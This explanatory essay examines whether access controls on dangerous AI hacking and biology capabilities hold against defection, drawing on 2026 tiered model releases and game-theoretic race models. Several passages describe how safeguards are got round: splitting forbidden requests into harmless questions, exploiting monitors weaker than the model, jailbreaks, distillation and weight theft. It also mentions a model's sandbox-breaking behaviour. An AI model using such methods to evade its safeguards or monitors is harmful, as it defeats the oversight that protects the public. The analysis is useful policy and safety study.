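# Whether restrictions on access to dangerous AI capabilities hold against defection

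## What access controls on AI capabilities are and what it means to defect from them

In November 2026 the American AI company Anthropic released one model in two versions. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.2, which has safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology. Claude Mythos 5.2 has relaxed safeguards and is available only to organisations that pass the company's checks, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

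An access control is a rule or technical barrier that determines who may build, hold or use an AI capability. A control regime is a set of access controls together with the people who run, obey and enforce them. Its durability is how long it keeps the capability from those it excludes. Durability depends a good deal on defection, which means breaking a restriction one has accepted, or acquiring the capability despite a restriction that others have imposed. A regime lasts as long as those who could defect prefer not to, or someone stops them.

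### From open weights to a ban on building

Access controls vary in strictness. Open-weight models are the least restricted, because anyone can download, run and modify their weights (the numbers that training produces). Users can also remove any safeguards the developer built in. Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, is the most downloaded family of models on the sharing site Hugging Face, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI.

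Under a tighter restriction, the developer keeps the weights on servers it controls, takes requests from everyone and filters them. Fable works this way. Separate AI systems called classifiers screen the requests, and when one flags a request, another model answers in Fable's place. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the classifiers stop penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's consent to find weaknesses), writing exploits (code that turns a software flaw into a working attack) and most biology research.

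The next type of control is vetted tiers, where the developer checks who a customer is and relaxes the filters further at each tier. OpenAI had three tiers in May 2026, and The Decoder's *OpenAI opens GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted security researchers* describes how each responded to a request for a working exploit for a known flaw. The public model refused. The middle tier wrote and documented the code. The specialist model also attacked a test server, took it over and read out its system information.

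Access does not always increase evenly from one tier to the next. OpenAI's later programme, Daybreak, has a Blue tier, which OpenAI recommends to most defenders for work such as code review and malware analysis, and a Red tier with models trained for authorised attacks. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that in the company's own tests in August, the Red tier's specialist model responded to 95% of requests tied to advanced cybersecurity work, compared with 2% for the Blue version of the general model and 1.5% for the public version. ANI's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports a similar gap between a newer pair of models in November. On a benchmark of remote attacks, the specialist model completed 95% of the tasks and the Blue version refused them all. For requests of this kind, Blue access therefore adds little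 to public access, and users have to pass the vetting for Red to get substantially more help.

Limiting access to a short list of partners is stricter than verifying individual users. AFP's *OpenAI announces restricted-access cybersecurity model* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic offered the first Mythos model to about 40 large technology firms under the name Project Glasswing, while OpenAI's scheme that month admitted thousands of verified individuals.

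Under government-only use, the state keeps the capability for itself. The arrangements of 2026 come close to this but still allow some use outside government. An executive order in June set up a voluntary framework for the US government to vet the most advanced systems for up to 30 days before their public release, and later that month OpenAI limited a new model to customers the Trump administration had approved, as O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*. RUSI objects less to tiers themselves than to how governments and companies set them. A classified threshold determines which models the order covers, so nobody outside can inspect the criteria. The European Union's AI Office, by contrast, gets its powers to examine models from a published statute.

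The far end of the scale is a ban on building, under which nobody may train a model with the capability. Most regimes between the ends are partial, meaning that some actors hold the capability lawfully and others do not. A regime is extreme if it allows the capability to everyone, to a single authority, or to nobody. Government-only use is therefore extreme if one authority holds the capability and partial if several governments do.

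### Chips, training, weights and use

Controls on an AI capability can act on the chips it needs, the training run, the weights that the run produces, or the service that answers requests. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a proposal modelled on nuclear strategy, divides its measures against terrorists and other rogue actors in much the same way: states track high-end chips and stem smuggling, developers guard the weights against theft, and companies detect and block malicious requests. At the training stage, a government could forbid runs above a certain size, for instance, or a developer could try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model.

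Filters, vetted tiers and partner lists all restrict the use of a model. A developer can set them up quickly and adjust them every month, but they hold only while the weights are secure. A thief with a copy of the weights has no classifier to get past. A developer that publishes the weights gives up control of both the weights and their use, which leaves only chips and training to restrict. A ban on building a dangerous capability also has to restrict chips and training. Unlike use controls, it therefore hinders harmless work, which needs the same chips and much of the same training.

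### Why hacking and biology

Developers single out these two fields because a model could help a malicious person do serious harm in ways a search engine could not. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls such help "uplift", the usual term. There is direct evidence of it in hacking. OpenAI says that researchers using its GPT-6 Cyber model developed working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers, and that 588 of those flaws were previously unknown. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, explains that the exploits could give an attacker with ordinary local access the highest level of control over a machine.

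The biological evidence relies more on extrapolation. Anthropic asked its models to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the outer shell of an adeno-associated virus, which gene therapies use as a carrier. Mythos-class models beat specialised protein models without explicit training for the task. Anthropic reasoned that the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus, and it widened its block from a narrow set of bioweapons questions to most requests about biology and chemistry. The test covered only one step of a benign task, not the design of a weapon, and the company concedes that the new block is broader than it would like.

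The restrictions in the two fields also serve different purposes. Glasswing gave defenders time to find and fix flaws before similar models became generally available or reached malicious actors, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. A restriction with that aim only has to last until the flaws are fixed. Some participants reported at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July 2026, but Anthropic has not published what share have been fixed, as unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) points out, so it is hard to tell whether this restriction will last long enough. Nobody can patch the human body like software, so a restriction on biological capabilities would presumably have to last much longer to do comparable good.

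### Access by credential

An attacker might ask many of the same questions as a vaccine researcher. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of asking which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. An attacker can split a forbidden request into ordinary questions like this one. A filter that checks only the text must then either refuse the researcher or answer the attacker. Asking users for a reason helps little, because anyone can invent one.

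Wybitul proposes taking the context from outside the conversation. A classifier sorts each output into a risk category, such as advanced virology, and the system checks whether the user holds the credential for that category. Harmless content needs no credential, and the system refuses clearly harmful requests from anyone. A first version would have two levels. Most uses would require no verification, while advanced bioengineering, chemical synthesis and advanced cybersecurity would require an organisational email address and confirmation from the institution, both checked by an outside firm. In borderline cases the model would still answer, but the system would keep fuller logs for later review.

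Wybitul also suggests building the classifier into the model. Training would concentrate the virology knowledge in a small module, and any activation of that module would trigger the credential check. This would avoid relying on a separate monitor, which is often weaker than the model it monitors, a gap that a clever user can exploit. Nobody has shown that this approach works in large language models with such modules, and the paper is a proposal without experiments.

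The vetted programmes of 2026 are based on an idea often called structured access, in which the developer keeps the model and lets people use it according to who they are and what they need. A credential is good evidence of who someone is, but weak evidence of what they will do with the model's answers. It also can't restrict a person running an open-weight model at home.

### Four kinds of defector

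A developer can release a capability that its rivals withhold. It first needs a model of comparable ability, which takes chips, money and skilled staff. It can then easily publish the weights or switch off the filters. Rivals cannot prevent this, but the developer's own government may be able to. According to RUSI, the US Commerce Secretary ordered Anthropic on 12 June 2026 to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, and the company complied by shutting out every customer. The US government has no such power over a developer in China. A company that never agreed to withhold a capability breaks no promise by releasing it, but the capability spreads just as much as if it had broken one.

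An approved user can pass access on by sharing a login, reselling answers or submitting an outsider's requests as its own, none of which takes technical skill. The developer is best placed to stop this because it can monitor traffic and close accounts, but customers dislike being monitored. Anthropic announced in June that it would keep all Mythos and Fable traffic for 30 days to spot attacks. After customers objected, it began in November to let businesses store the records themselves and hold the encryption keys. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that Anthropic's software occasionally scans the records and alerts the company if it finds signs of an attack, but Anthropic cannot read the data behind the alert.

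It is not always clear what counts as passing access on. When the Indian software firm Data Ingenious gained access to Mythos 5.2, its chief executive wrote that Mythos security was "now delivered to our customers", according to The Tech Portal's *India's Data Ingenious now has access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5.2* (2026). There is no suggestion of a breach. OpenAI explicitly allows companies such as Accenture and IBM to build its models into services for their clients, according to Axios. But services like these add people whom the developer checks only indirectly, and the more such services there are, the harder it is to enforce a rule against sharing.

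Outsiders can get round a model's safeguards, copy the capability or rebuild it. A prompt or script that gets round the safeguards is called a jailbreak. An external bug bounty on Fable 5 ran for more than 1,000 hours without producing a universal jailbreak, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic thinks complete prevention is probably impossible and aims to make jailbreaks slow and costly enough to catch. Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another to copy its abilities, requires a large supply of answers, so the developer can try to detect the pattern and cut off access. Stealing the weights requires a break-in, so the defence is ordinary security. The developer can't stop an outsider from training a similar model from scratch, and only controls on chips or training will slow that work. The length of the delay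 depends on the replication lag, the interval between a capability's first appearance and its appearance in a model outside the restriction.

Some outsiders will not need the restricted model. RUSI cites Anthropic's account of a Chinese state-sponsored group that used a commercially available model, with custom software built around it, to automate most of an operation against about thirty targets in late 2025.

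Finally, a state can accept an agreement and secretly break it, though for AI this is still largely hypothetical. The state would have to hide a large project, including its chips, data centre, power supply and staff. No court or police force has authority over states, so only other states could stop it, and they would have to detect the violation within the response window, the time in which they can still respond effectively. They would most fear breakout, a defection that gains a decisive advantage before anyone can respond. Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to respond to such an attempt with sabotage, from covert interference with training runs to strikes on data centres, and they argue that the threat of sabotage already shapes relations between the AI powers.

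### Two senses of stability

A regime is stable from within if nobody inside it prefers to break the rule, and stable from outside if outsiders cannot easily get round it. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose, has terms for such preferences, and an example with two village bakers is enough to explain those terms.

Two bakers agree to close on Sundays. Each cares about takings, rest and reputation, so a payoff is a single number for how good an outcome is for a baker overall. Suppose one baker's payoffs are as follows, and the other's are the same with the roles swapped.

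| | The rival closes | The rival opens |
|---|---|---|
| This baker closes | 5 | 2 |
| This baker opens | 8 | 3 |

A best reply is the choice with the highest payoff given what the others do. If the rival closes, a baker gets 8 by opening and 5 by closing. If the rival opens, the baker gets 3 by opening and 2 by closing. Opening is the best reply either way, so both bakers open and get 3 each, although they would get 5 each if both closed. An equilibrium is a situation in which everyone is making a best reply, so nobody gains by changing course alone. Both bakers opening is an equilibrium, but both keeping the agreement to close is not.

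Now suppose the villagers resent a broken promise and take their weekday custom elsewhere, so any baker who opens loses 4. Opening against a closed rival now earns 4, less than the 5 from closing, and opening against an open rival earns −1, less than the 2 from closing. Closing is now the best reply in both cases, so the agreement is self-enforcing, meaning that each party prefers to keep it without a higher authority compelling it. A fine of 4 from the parish council would change the payoffs in the same way, but it requires a council that is willing to collect it. With these numbers, closing is the best reply in both cases only if the penalty exceeds 3, the gain from opening while the rival stays closed.

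Then a supermarket on the main road starts opening on Sundays. Neither baker has broken the agreement or wants to, but the villagers can now buy bread on Sundays anyway. A group of developers could end up in the same position, all withholding a capability that an open-weight model already provides. For example, some security researchers say the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who run open-weight models with the guardrails removed, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report.

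Restrictions can also fail from within. If chips are scarce enough, outsiders may have no way to get the capability, while one member of the group stands to gain so much from releasing it that it defects. Releases by outsiders can lead members to defect too, because a developer that loses customers to an unrestricted model has less reason to keep withholding its own, particularly if releasing it would by then add little to the danger.

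Full openness is trivially stable in both senses, because without a rule, insiders have nothing to break and outsiders have nothing to get around. This does not mean that openness is safe or desirable.

Openness is also hard to reverse, because a regime that can loosen access at any time cannot tighten it again once a model's weights are public. When the Commerce Department's order arrived in June, Anthropic could cut off every user of Fable 5, and two weeks later it could restore Mythos 5 to a small group of defenders, as O'Brien reported. Had the company published the weights, neither it nor the government could have recalled the copies, and no later safeguard would have reached them. A single developer with a capable model can make access open for everyone by releasing the weights, whereas a ban on building requires every capable developer and state to hold back.

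## What a defector gains and loses

If two governments agree to keep a dangerous AI capability out of general use, four quantities determine whether each has reason to comply. The first, g, is the advantage of defecting alone, such as a military lead, minus the cost of acquiring the capability. The second, l, is what a party loses if it complies while the other defects. The other two are harms that both parties suffer equally, because criminals who obtain a hacking tool don't use it only in the country that let it out. Each party suffers h1 when one defects and h2 when both do.

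Each party gets 0 if both comply and −h2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets g − h1 and the complier gets −l − h1. A party does better by defecting against a complier if g exceeds h1. It does better by defecting against another defector if −h2 exceeds −l − h1, or equivalently if l exceeds h2 − h1. This second condition means that the loss from being the only one to comply is greater than the extra harm from a second defection.

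If both conditions hold, each party does better by defecting whatever the other does, as was true of the two bakers who could not keep their Sundays free. Both therefore defect and get −h2, although both would have preferred 0. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which the mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at the research organisation RAND in 1950. It is named after two suspects who each gain by betraying the other.

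If h1 exceeds g while l still exceeds h2 − h1, the game is a stag hunt. The name comes from a story about two hunters who can bring down a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Each side does best by doing what the other does, so there are two equilibria, one where both comply and one where both defect. The table illustrates both games. The values of g and l are 5 in each, and only the harms differ.

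| What the parties do | Payoff to this party | Dilemma (h1 = 2, h2 = 3) | Stag hunt (h1 = 6, h2 = 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both comply | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| This party defects alone | g − h1 | 3 | −1 |
| Only the other defects | −l − h1 | −7 | −11 |
| Both defect | −h2 | −3 | −8 |

With the lower harms, a party gains 3 by defecting if the other complies. If the other defects, it loses 3 by defecting too and 7 by complying. With the higher harms, a party loses 1 if it alone defects, so it would rather comply as long as the other does. If it expects the other to defect, it will still defect, because it would lose 8 that way and 11 by complying.

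Enforcement serves a different purpose in each game. In the dilemma, a party defects even when it is certain that the other will comply, so reassurance alone achieves nothing and somebody has to impose a penalty. A penalty above 3 makes complying the best reply to compliance, and one above 4 makes it the best reply to anything. In the stag hunt, mutual compliance is an equilibrium without any penalty, but each party lacks confidence in the other. If q is the probability that the other complies, complying yields −11(1 − q) on average and defecting yields −q − 8(1 − q), so complying is better only if q is above 75%. Verification can provide that confidence. A penalty of just 1, which would change nobody's choice in the dilemma, also helps by lowering the required confidence to 50%.

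Parties act on the harm they expect, so the same technology can produce either game. Convincing governments that a capability is more dangerous than they thought can partly replace a penalty, but only if both are convinced. Suppose one government believes in the lower harms and the other in the higher ones. The first defects whatever the second does. The second would comply if the first did, but it expects the first to defect, so it defects too and ends up with a payoff of −8 by its own estimate.

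The game can also change with the stage at which a restriction applies. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, uses nuclear weapons as an example. A country loses 1 by building them, but takes 2 from its opponent if it gets them first. If both build, each loses 1 and the result is a standoff. Building is the better choice whatever the opponent does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. Using the weapons when both sides can retaliate is a stag hunt, on the essay's assumptions. Two states might likewise race to build an AI capability and still have good reason to agree not to release it.

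### RAND's race to artificial general intelligence

RAND has since applied the dilemma to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose once, simultaneously, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that gives less priority to reducing risk. Exactly one country will develop AGI and receive A, while the other receives B. If they go at the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance drops to x, which is less than half. If either accelerates, both suffer a harm c, which covers loss of control over the AI, its misuse to make weapons, and war between great powers. The countries are identical and make the same estimates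 of all these quantities.

A country that accelerates against a slower rival raises its expected prize by (0.5 − x)(A − B). The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if that gain exceeds the shared cost, c, and in a coordination game with the two equilibria of a stag hunt if it is less than c. For example, if A is 100, B is 40 and x is 0.3, the gain is 0.2 × 60 = 12, and the dilemma lasts until the countries estimate the shared cost at more than 12.

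Here g and l both equal this gain, and h1 and h2 both equal c. Abraham and colleagues assume that a second accelerating country adds no harm, so h2 − h1 is zero and accelerating is always the best reply to acceleration. They acknowledge that a catastrophe might be more likely with two countries accelerating than with one, which would change the game.

In a repeated version of the game, the countries choose again each round until AGI arrives. In each round there is a probability p that it does not arrive, in which case the countries collect interim returns from ordinary AI progress. Each country can now threaten to accelerate permanently as soon as the other does, a strategy called a grim trigger. If the interim returns are the same whatever the countries do, cooperation under this threat requires c > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B). With the numbers above and p at 90%, a shared cost of just over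 1.2 is enough, compared with 12 in the single-round game, because a country that accelerates first probably won't reach AGI before its rival speeds up too. The threat is a much weaker deterrent when AGI seems close. With p at 20%, the shared cost has to exceed 9.6. The threat also depends on the rival noticing the acceleration within a round.

Abraham and colleagues suggest two ways out of the dilemma. One is common knowledge of the danger, meaning that each country recognises it and knows that the other does too. This could move the countries to the coordination game. The other is verification that lets each country show it is keeping to the slower pace. Abraham and colleagues cite nuclear arms control and the Biological Weapons Convention as evidence that recognising a common danger can lead rivals to restrain themselves.

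Nobody has measured A, B or c, so the model cannot show which game the United States and China are playing. It also leaves out any advantage of coming second. If a laggard can easily copy the leader, B moves closer to A and there is less reason to hurry, but easy copying also makes a capability harder to withhold.

### Laggards, hostility and secrecy

Real rivals are rarely evenly matched. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary paper, models two states that learn about a military technology over time. In each period, a state can wait or deploy the technology, choosing how powerful a version to use. A more powerful version is more likely to win the contest but also more likely to cause a disaster that hits both states. Winning is worth 0, a disaster −1 and losing −e, where e stands for enmity and lies between 0 and 1, so a disaster is always worse than losing.

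A state that is far behind waits because it has little to gain from a gamble, while one that has drawn level can compete with a safer version of the technology. A laggard is dangerous when it is hostile enough to hate losing and capable enough to have a decent chance of winning if it takes a risk. Stafford and colleagues compare it to a runner who is still in contention but can win only by cutting corners. The leader may then take more risk as well, to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. In this situation, the danger falls if the laggard catches up. Where enmity is moderate or the laggard's technology is poor, catching up increases the danger, because the laggard holds back until it is closer to the leader.

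Restrictions that keep a rival behind, such as export controls on chips, could therefore lower or raise the risk of disaster. A rival left hopelessly behind may give up, but a hostile one left a single step behind may gamble. Stafford and colleagues warn against concluding that outsiders should help laggards catch up or push leaders further ahead. They think it may be better to use rewards and penalties to keep both sides from deploying, or to reduce hostility, since more hostility never lowers the risk of disaster in their model.

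Safer technology can increase the overall risk of disaster. In one worked example with enmity at 0.3, both states always deploy their most powerful version if the chance that doing so causes disaster is below about 17%. Between roughly 17% and 20%, the laggard holds back, and above 20% the leader also waits while it is ahead. An improvement that lowers the chance from just above 17% to just below it therefore raises the overall risk, because both states then deploy at full power. The percentages depend on the example's other values, but this effect, known as risk compensation, appears across a wide range of those values.

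Risk compensation also occurs in the game with four quantities. Suppose the technology in the table's stag hunt becomes safer, so that h1 falls from 6 to 4 and h2 from 8 to 6. The advantage of defecting alone is still 5, which now exceeds h1, so the game becomes a dilemma. Two parties that could have complied and got 0 both defect and get −6. Further safety improvements then only help, because both parties are already defecting. Similarly, if a restricted model gets better safeguards, its developer may release it sooner or more widely, which would offset some of the benefit.

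Stafford and colleagues assume that each state can see how much the other knows. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop that assumption. Each of their two states has some level of research capability and decides how much performance to give up for safety. Luck also affects who wins. The more decisive a race is, the more a small lead in performance improves a state's chance of winning. In their formula, a lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning when decisiveness is 1, 73% when it is 10 and 99% when it is 50. A more decisive race therefore increases what a state can gain by cutting safety, and usually raises the risk of disaster.

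When rivals can see each other's capability, a state that learns it is far behind competes less, but two states that learn they are level cut safety drastically. In the simulations, with the particular settings used, the safety cuts outweigh the reduced competition only when decisiveness is above about 6. In less decisive races, openness makes a disaster less likely.

The missile race of the 1950s shows what can happen when a state has to guess at a rival's progress. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The Soviet Union offered no evidence, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviets were far ahead. The United States built missiles as fast as it could, and by 1961 it had 40 to the Soviet Union's 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues contrast this with the Space Race, which began when the Sputnik satellite publicly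 revealed how close the rivals were. They add two quieter cases, South Africa's nuclear programme, which it hid from its rivals, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states accept an openly known gap. With one case for each combination of secrecy and gap between rivals, the examples illustrate the model but hardly test it. The Space Race is also an awkward example of high risk, since Emery-Xu and colleagues concede that it was probably safer than many other technology races.

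In the basic version of the model, only the winner can cause a disaster. In an extension where the loser's carelessness can also cause one, both states spend less on safety, because each bears the full burden of its own caution but gets only part of the benefit. This version fits AI better, because a developer in second place can publish weights that do nearly as much harm as the leader's.

### Whether restraint has to be a dilemma

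In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, argues that people are too quick to see AI development as a prisoner's dilemma. In his example, two countries could each rush to build superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. The chance of human extinction is 50% if a country builds it first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. A country that expects its rival to rush has good reason to rush too, because building it first lowers the chance of extinction and gives it a better world if humanity survives. But if the rival holds back, rushing adds 40 percentage points of extinction risk in exchange for more influence over the world that remains. Carlsmith thinks a country could easily decide that this isn't worth it, which would make the game a stag hunt, where each side prefers to hold back if the other does.

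How easily mutual restraint beats rushing alone depends on how bad the country thinks it would be to lose. Let extinction count as 0, a world led by the country itself as 1 and a world led by its rival as r, and suppose that mutual restraint leads to a world valued halfway between 1 and r. Rushing alone is then worth 0.5, and mutual restraint is worth 0.9 × (1 + r)/2. Restraint is better if r is above about 0.11. A government would face the dilemma again only if it considered life under its rival almost as bad as extinction. Some politicians talk this way, though the position is hard to hold on reflection.

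The only equilibrium could even be one in which both parties hold back. Carlsmith notes that a second country's rush may add danger, because its attempt to control its AI could fail where the first country's succeeded. If this added danger, h2 − h1, exceeds l, a party does better by complying even when the other defects. For example, if h1 is 6 and h2 is 12, with g and l still at 5, a party gets −11 by complying against a defector and −12 by joining in, so it complies whatever the other party does.

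Katzke and Futerman (2024) make a similar argument about military competition in *The Manhattan Trap*. They start from the usual assumptions behind racing, that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first. They argue that, on those assumptions, a race could provoke a war between great powers, end in loss of control or undermine liberal democracy. They conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which cooperation is in their interest if they can rely on each other.

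*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) takes the opposite view, that the danger makes no difference to the decision to wait or deploy. It argues that a shared catastrophe, however large, appears identically in every player's payoff and so cancels out. The disagreement is about what a country thinks its own restraint would achieve. If someone else is certain to deploy and a second deployment adds no danger, the country faces the same catastrophe either way, so h1 equals h2 and any positive l is enough to make it defect. If its restraint might keep the capability out of the world altogether, the harm counts in full against defecting. Carlsmith's stag hunt includes both situations, depending on what the country expects its rival to do.

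Which expectation is reasonable may depend on who is ahead. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a leader and a laggard who choose between pausing and racing, and assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, based on surveys of researchers. Both pause if both fear catastrophe enough, and both race if neither does, especially when they are nearly level. Between these cases, the model can produce a stag hunt, in which each does best by matching the other's choice. It can also produce an asymmetric outcome called subversion, in which the leader pauses because it fears a disaster and has a good chance of winning anyway, and the laggard takes the opportunity to race. A leader that withholds a capability on its own therefore cannot assume that others will follow.

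Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments are becoming more likely to see a pause as in their interest, because the perceived risk is rising. They cite a 2023 open letter with more than 30,000 signatures and a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. Some of the authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which published the letter and has called for a prohibition. The paper has not been peer reviewed. A larger problem is that signatures and polls don't measure how much of a lead a government would give up for safety.

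Carlsmith does not claim that slowing down is the likely outcome. An actor that thinks the danger is imaginary will rush regardless, and wouldn't want an agreement under which everyone slowed down. He also worries that a government gives its rivals a reason to defect when it treats their defection as inevitable. A credible willingness to cooperate makes cooperation more likely.

### When one release is enough

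Many capabilities will eventually be within reach of more than two actors, and a single release of a model's weights can end a restriction for all of them. h2 − h1 is then close to zero, so even a small loss from complying will make the other actors defect.

If each of n actors independently has a 5% chance of defecting over some period, the probability that the restriction holds is 0.95^n, which is 77% for 5 actors and 36% for 20. For 20 actors to reach 77%, each actor's chance of defecting would have to fall to about 1.3%.

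Some actors are more likely to defect than others. If 19 actors each have a 1% chance of defecting and one has a 60% chance, the restriction holds with a probability of 33%. Halving the risk from all 19 reliable actors raises this to 36%, while halving the risk from the unreliable one raises it to 58%. Enforcement effort is therefore better focused on the most likely defector than spread evenly, provided anyone can tell which actor that is.

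A defector may have good intentions. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers agents who all want to serve the common good and can each take some step alone, such as publishing a discovery. Each estimates the step's value with some random error and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. Whether the step is taken therefore depends on the most optimistic agent, whose estimate is likely to be too high. If p is the chance that one agent mistakes a harmful step for a good one, the chance that at least one of n agents does so is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. One agent alone makes the mistake 16% of the time. The chance that at least one agent makes it is about 50% with four agents and 97% with 20.

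Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and each had decided to keep it secret. Then the staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced the mechanism together and published it because they believed that nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. The unilateralist's curse is most serious when a step cannot be undone, such as releasing a model's weights. Fines that cancel out commercial gain may not stop a developer that believes it is helping the world.

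Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which agents become less willing to act alone, until the group no longer acts too often. Agents can pool their evidence, although this may be unwise when the evidence is itself dangerous. An agent can also correct for the unilateralist's curse without consulting anyone, by asking what it should believe if everyone else had decided against the step. In one example with two agents, each should act only if it estimates the step's value at 0.54 or more. With four agents, the threshold rises to 1. The curse works in reverse when any member of a group can veto a step, because the most pessimistic member then decides and the group acts too seldom. A control regime that needed every member's consent before giving defenders access to a capability would have this problem.

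These calculations assume that the actors decide independently, which is unlikely. Developers read the same research and run similar tests, so they tend to make the same mistakes. If 20 actors, each with a 5% chance of defecting, always made the same choice, the restriction would hold with a probability of 95% rather than 36%, and the more their choices coincide, the closer the probability gets to 95%. A national regulator has a similar effect because it can restrain all the developers in its country at once, though a change of policy can also release them all at once. Carlsmith is more optimistic about regulation within countries than between them, since no international body has comparable authority.

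Actors also react to what they expect of one another, which can make a large group far less stable than the 5% figure suggests. In the stag hunt from the table, a party complies only if it is at least 75% sure that the other will. Suppose it instead faces several others, gives each a 5% chance of defecting, and loses as much if any of them defects as it did when its single rival defected. It is then 77% sure that five others will all comply, but only 74% sure that six will. Complying is therefore still its best choice in a group of six, but in a group of seven it defects, and so does everyone else who reasons the same way.

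## Competing developers and the restricted releases of 2026

A developer that withholds a capability gives up sales and some influence over how others use and regulate the technology. It bears these losses alone, while everyone shares the protection, which lasts only until a rival releases something similar.

Suppose a developer loses 2 a month in sales by withholding a model from some customers, and values preventing the resulting harm at 5 a month. Withholding then leaves it 3 a month better off. If a rival releases an equally capable model to everyone, attackers can use that instead, so the harm the developer still prevents is worth perhaps 0.5 a month to it. The customers it turns away can now go to the rival, so its lost sales rise to 4. Withholding now leaves it 3.5 a month worse off, and it has reason to stop even if it cares about the harm as much as before.

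Vetted access reduces the revenue a developer loses by restricting a model, because it can still sell to the customers who need the capability most. If vetted sales recover 1.5 of the original 2, withholding from everyone else is worthwhile as long as it prevents harm worth more than 0.5 a month. Vetted customers are valuable. Shao reports that the research firm Gartner forecast global spending of $51.3 billion on AI cybersecurity in 2026, nearly double the previous year's figure. RUSI adds that giving the US government early access may give a developer an advantage in government procurement. But each additional vetted customer also brings in revenue, so a developer always has a reason to approve more.

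### Two restricted releases and a quick tie

Anthropic announced the restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious software flaws. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. Anthropic did not plan to make the model generally available. AFP put the number of recipients at 40, but Anthropic gave it as 11 outside launch partners, including its competitor Google, plus more than 40 other organisations. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use.

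OpenAI followed a week later with GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its general model that refuses fewer security requests. According to OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), its Trusted Access for Cyber programme was expanding to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, but only the highest tiers could use the new model, and OpenAI started with a limited group of vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. Comparing 40 organisations with thousands of defenders therefore exaggerates the difference between the two releases. OpenAI objected to anyone deciding centrally who may defend themselves, and preferred objective identity checks that it could automate. This principle is reasonable, and it also serves OpenAI's commercial interest in having many customers.

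Anthropic's technical lead was short. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public, with filters, about 16 days after the Glasswing announcement. The UK's AI Security Institute tested it on 95 narrow hacking tasks. On the expert-level ones, GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% on average, Mythos Preview 68.6% and OpenAI's previous model 52.4%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. GPT-5.5 also completed the institute's simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 3, The Decoder reports, a difference too small to rank them. The test network had no active defences, as The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* notes, so the results don't show that either model could break into a well-defended company.

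Anthropic's restriction survived because OpenAI kept strict safeguards on its public models and gave the less filtered versions only to vetted defenders. But the restriction's value now depended on OpenAI's filters as well as Anthropic's. The White House had urged Anthropic not to widen access to Mythos, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026).

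On 7 May OpenAI previewed GPT-5.5-Cyber. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) says the company trained the model mainly to be more permissive and did not intend to make it much more capable. The public model therefore already had much the same ability, behind a filter.

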